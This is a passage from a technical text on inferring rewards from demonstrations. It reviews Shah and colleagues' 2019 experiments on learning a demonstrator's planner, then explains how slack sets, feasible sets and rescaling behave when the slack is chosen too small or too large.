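Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner can infer from modest assumptions. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the observed behaviour. Both their methods assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. One also assumes that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. The other assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal, so it first trains the network on a simulated optimal agent.

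The tests used 14 × 14 grids and 12 simulated demonstrators. Some were optimal, and others were short-sighted, tempted by nearby rewards, or over- or underconfident about risk. Each type was tested with and without random noise. The table shows the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over all 12 demonstrators.

| How the learner got its planner | Return |
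|---|---|
| Assumed an optimal demonstrator | 67% |
| Assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator | 80% |
| Learned it from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it, starting from near-optimality | 86% |
| Learned it, with neither assumption | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. The version without known rewards or a near-optimal start learned rewards that were almost useless, although they still fitted well. It predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions on new grids with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the version that started from near-optimality.

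Shah and colleagues conclude that learning a planner gains little compared with what the network's imprecise planning loses. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98 percent of the maximum, and the learned planners reached 87 to 89 percent. Their full results favour learning more than this comparison does. The exact planner averaged 96 percent over the six demonstrators without noise but only 48 percent over the six noisy ones, where the planner learned from known rewards averaged 92 percent. The networks date from 2019, and current ones may lose less precision. A better network wouldn't fix the failure without assumptions, because that has a different cause.

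Modest assumptions can therefore make a single estimate usable, at least in simulation. Shah and colleagues didn't construct sets, but an analyst could also use tasks with known rewards to choose the slack, η. Suppose the analyst measures the demonstrator's regret in 19 such tasks, with all rewards on the same scale, and sets η to the largest value. If the new task is exchangeable with these 19, and so no more likely than any of them to have the largest regret, its regret is at most η with at least 95 percent probability. The slack set then contains the true reward with that probability, apart from error in estimating the demonstrator's policy. Exchangeability is a strong condition, since people may be more or less careful in a paid experiment than at home.

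### Why an empty set seldom gives a warning

The set always contains the constant reward, however many demonstrators the analyst combines and however strict the limits, so the analyst can't rely on an empty set to reveal that the slack is too small. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but this doesn't exclude the constant reward, since a reward can be spread evenly over all states and actions.

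Excluding the constant reward requires an additional condition. Lazzati and colleagues define a feasible set for a demonstrator whose regret lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Any L above zero excludes constant rewards, but this is risky because it also excludes every reward under which the demonstrator is optimal. In the original two-state problem, L = 0.09 and U = 0.18 leave only rewards with r₁ − r₂ between 0.1 and 0.2, all of which favour the wrong state.

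Rescaling the candidates is safer and also excludes the constant reward, whose best and worst policies have the same value. For the demonstrator that makes a mistake in 1 percent of its choices, the two possible regrets are 0.01 and 0.99, so a slack of 0.005 leaves an empty set. From this, the analyst can correctly conclude that the slack is too small.

In conformal inverse optimisation, the calibration step has no solution if no cost vector makes an observed decision optimal, which can serve as a similar warning. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing such decisions with nearby ones that some cost vector can explain. This lets the calculation continue, but it also hides the fact that no cost vector explains the original decisions.

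A nonempty set can still exclude the true reward. After rescaling, the habitual demonstrator's regret is 0.6 if it prefers a, as it really does, and 0.4 if it prefers b. A slack below 0.4 leaves the set empty, a slack from 0.4 up to but not including 0.6 admits only the preference for b, and a slack of at least 0.6 admits both preferences. An analyst who raises the slack until the set is nonempty will stop at 0.4, as will one who starts with a generous slack and lowers it as far as possible without emptying the set, so both will end up with only the wrong preference.
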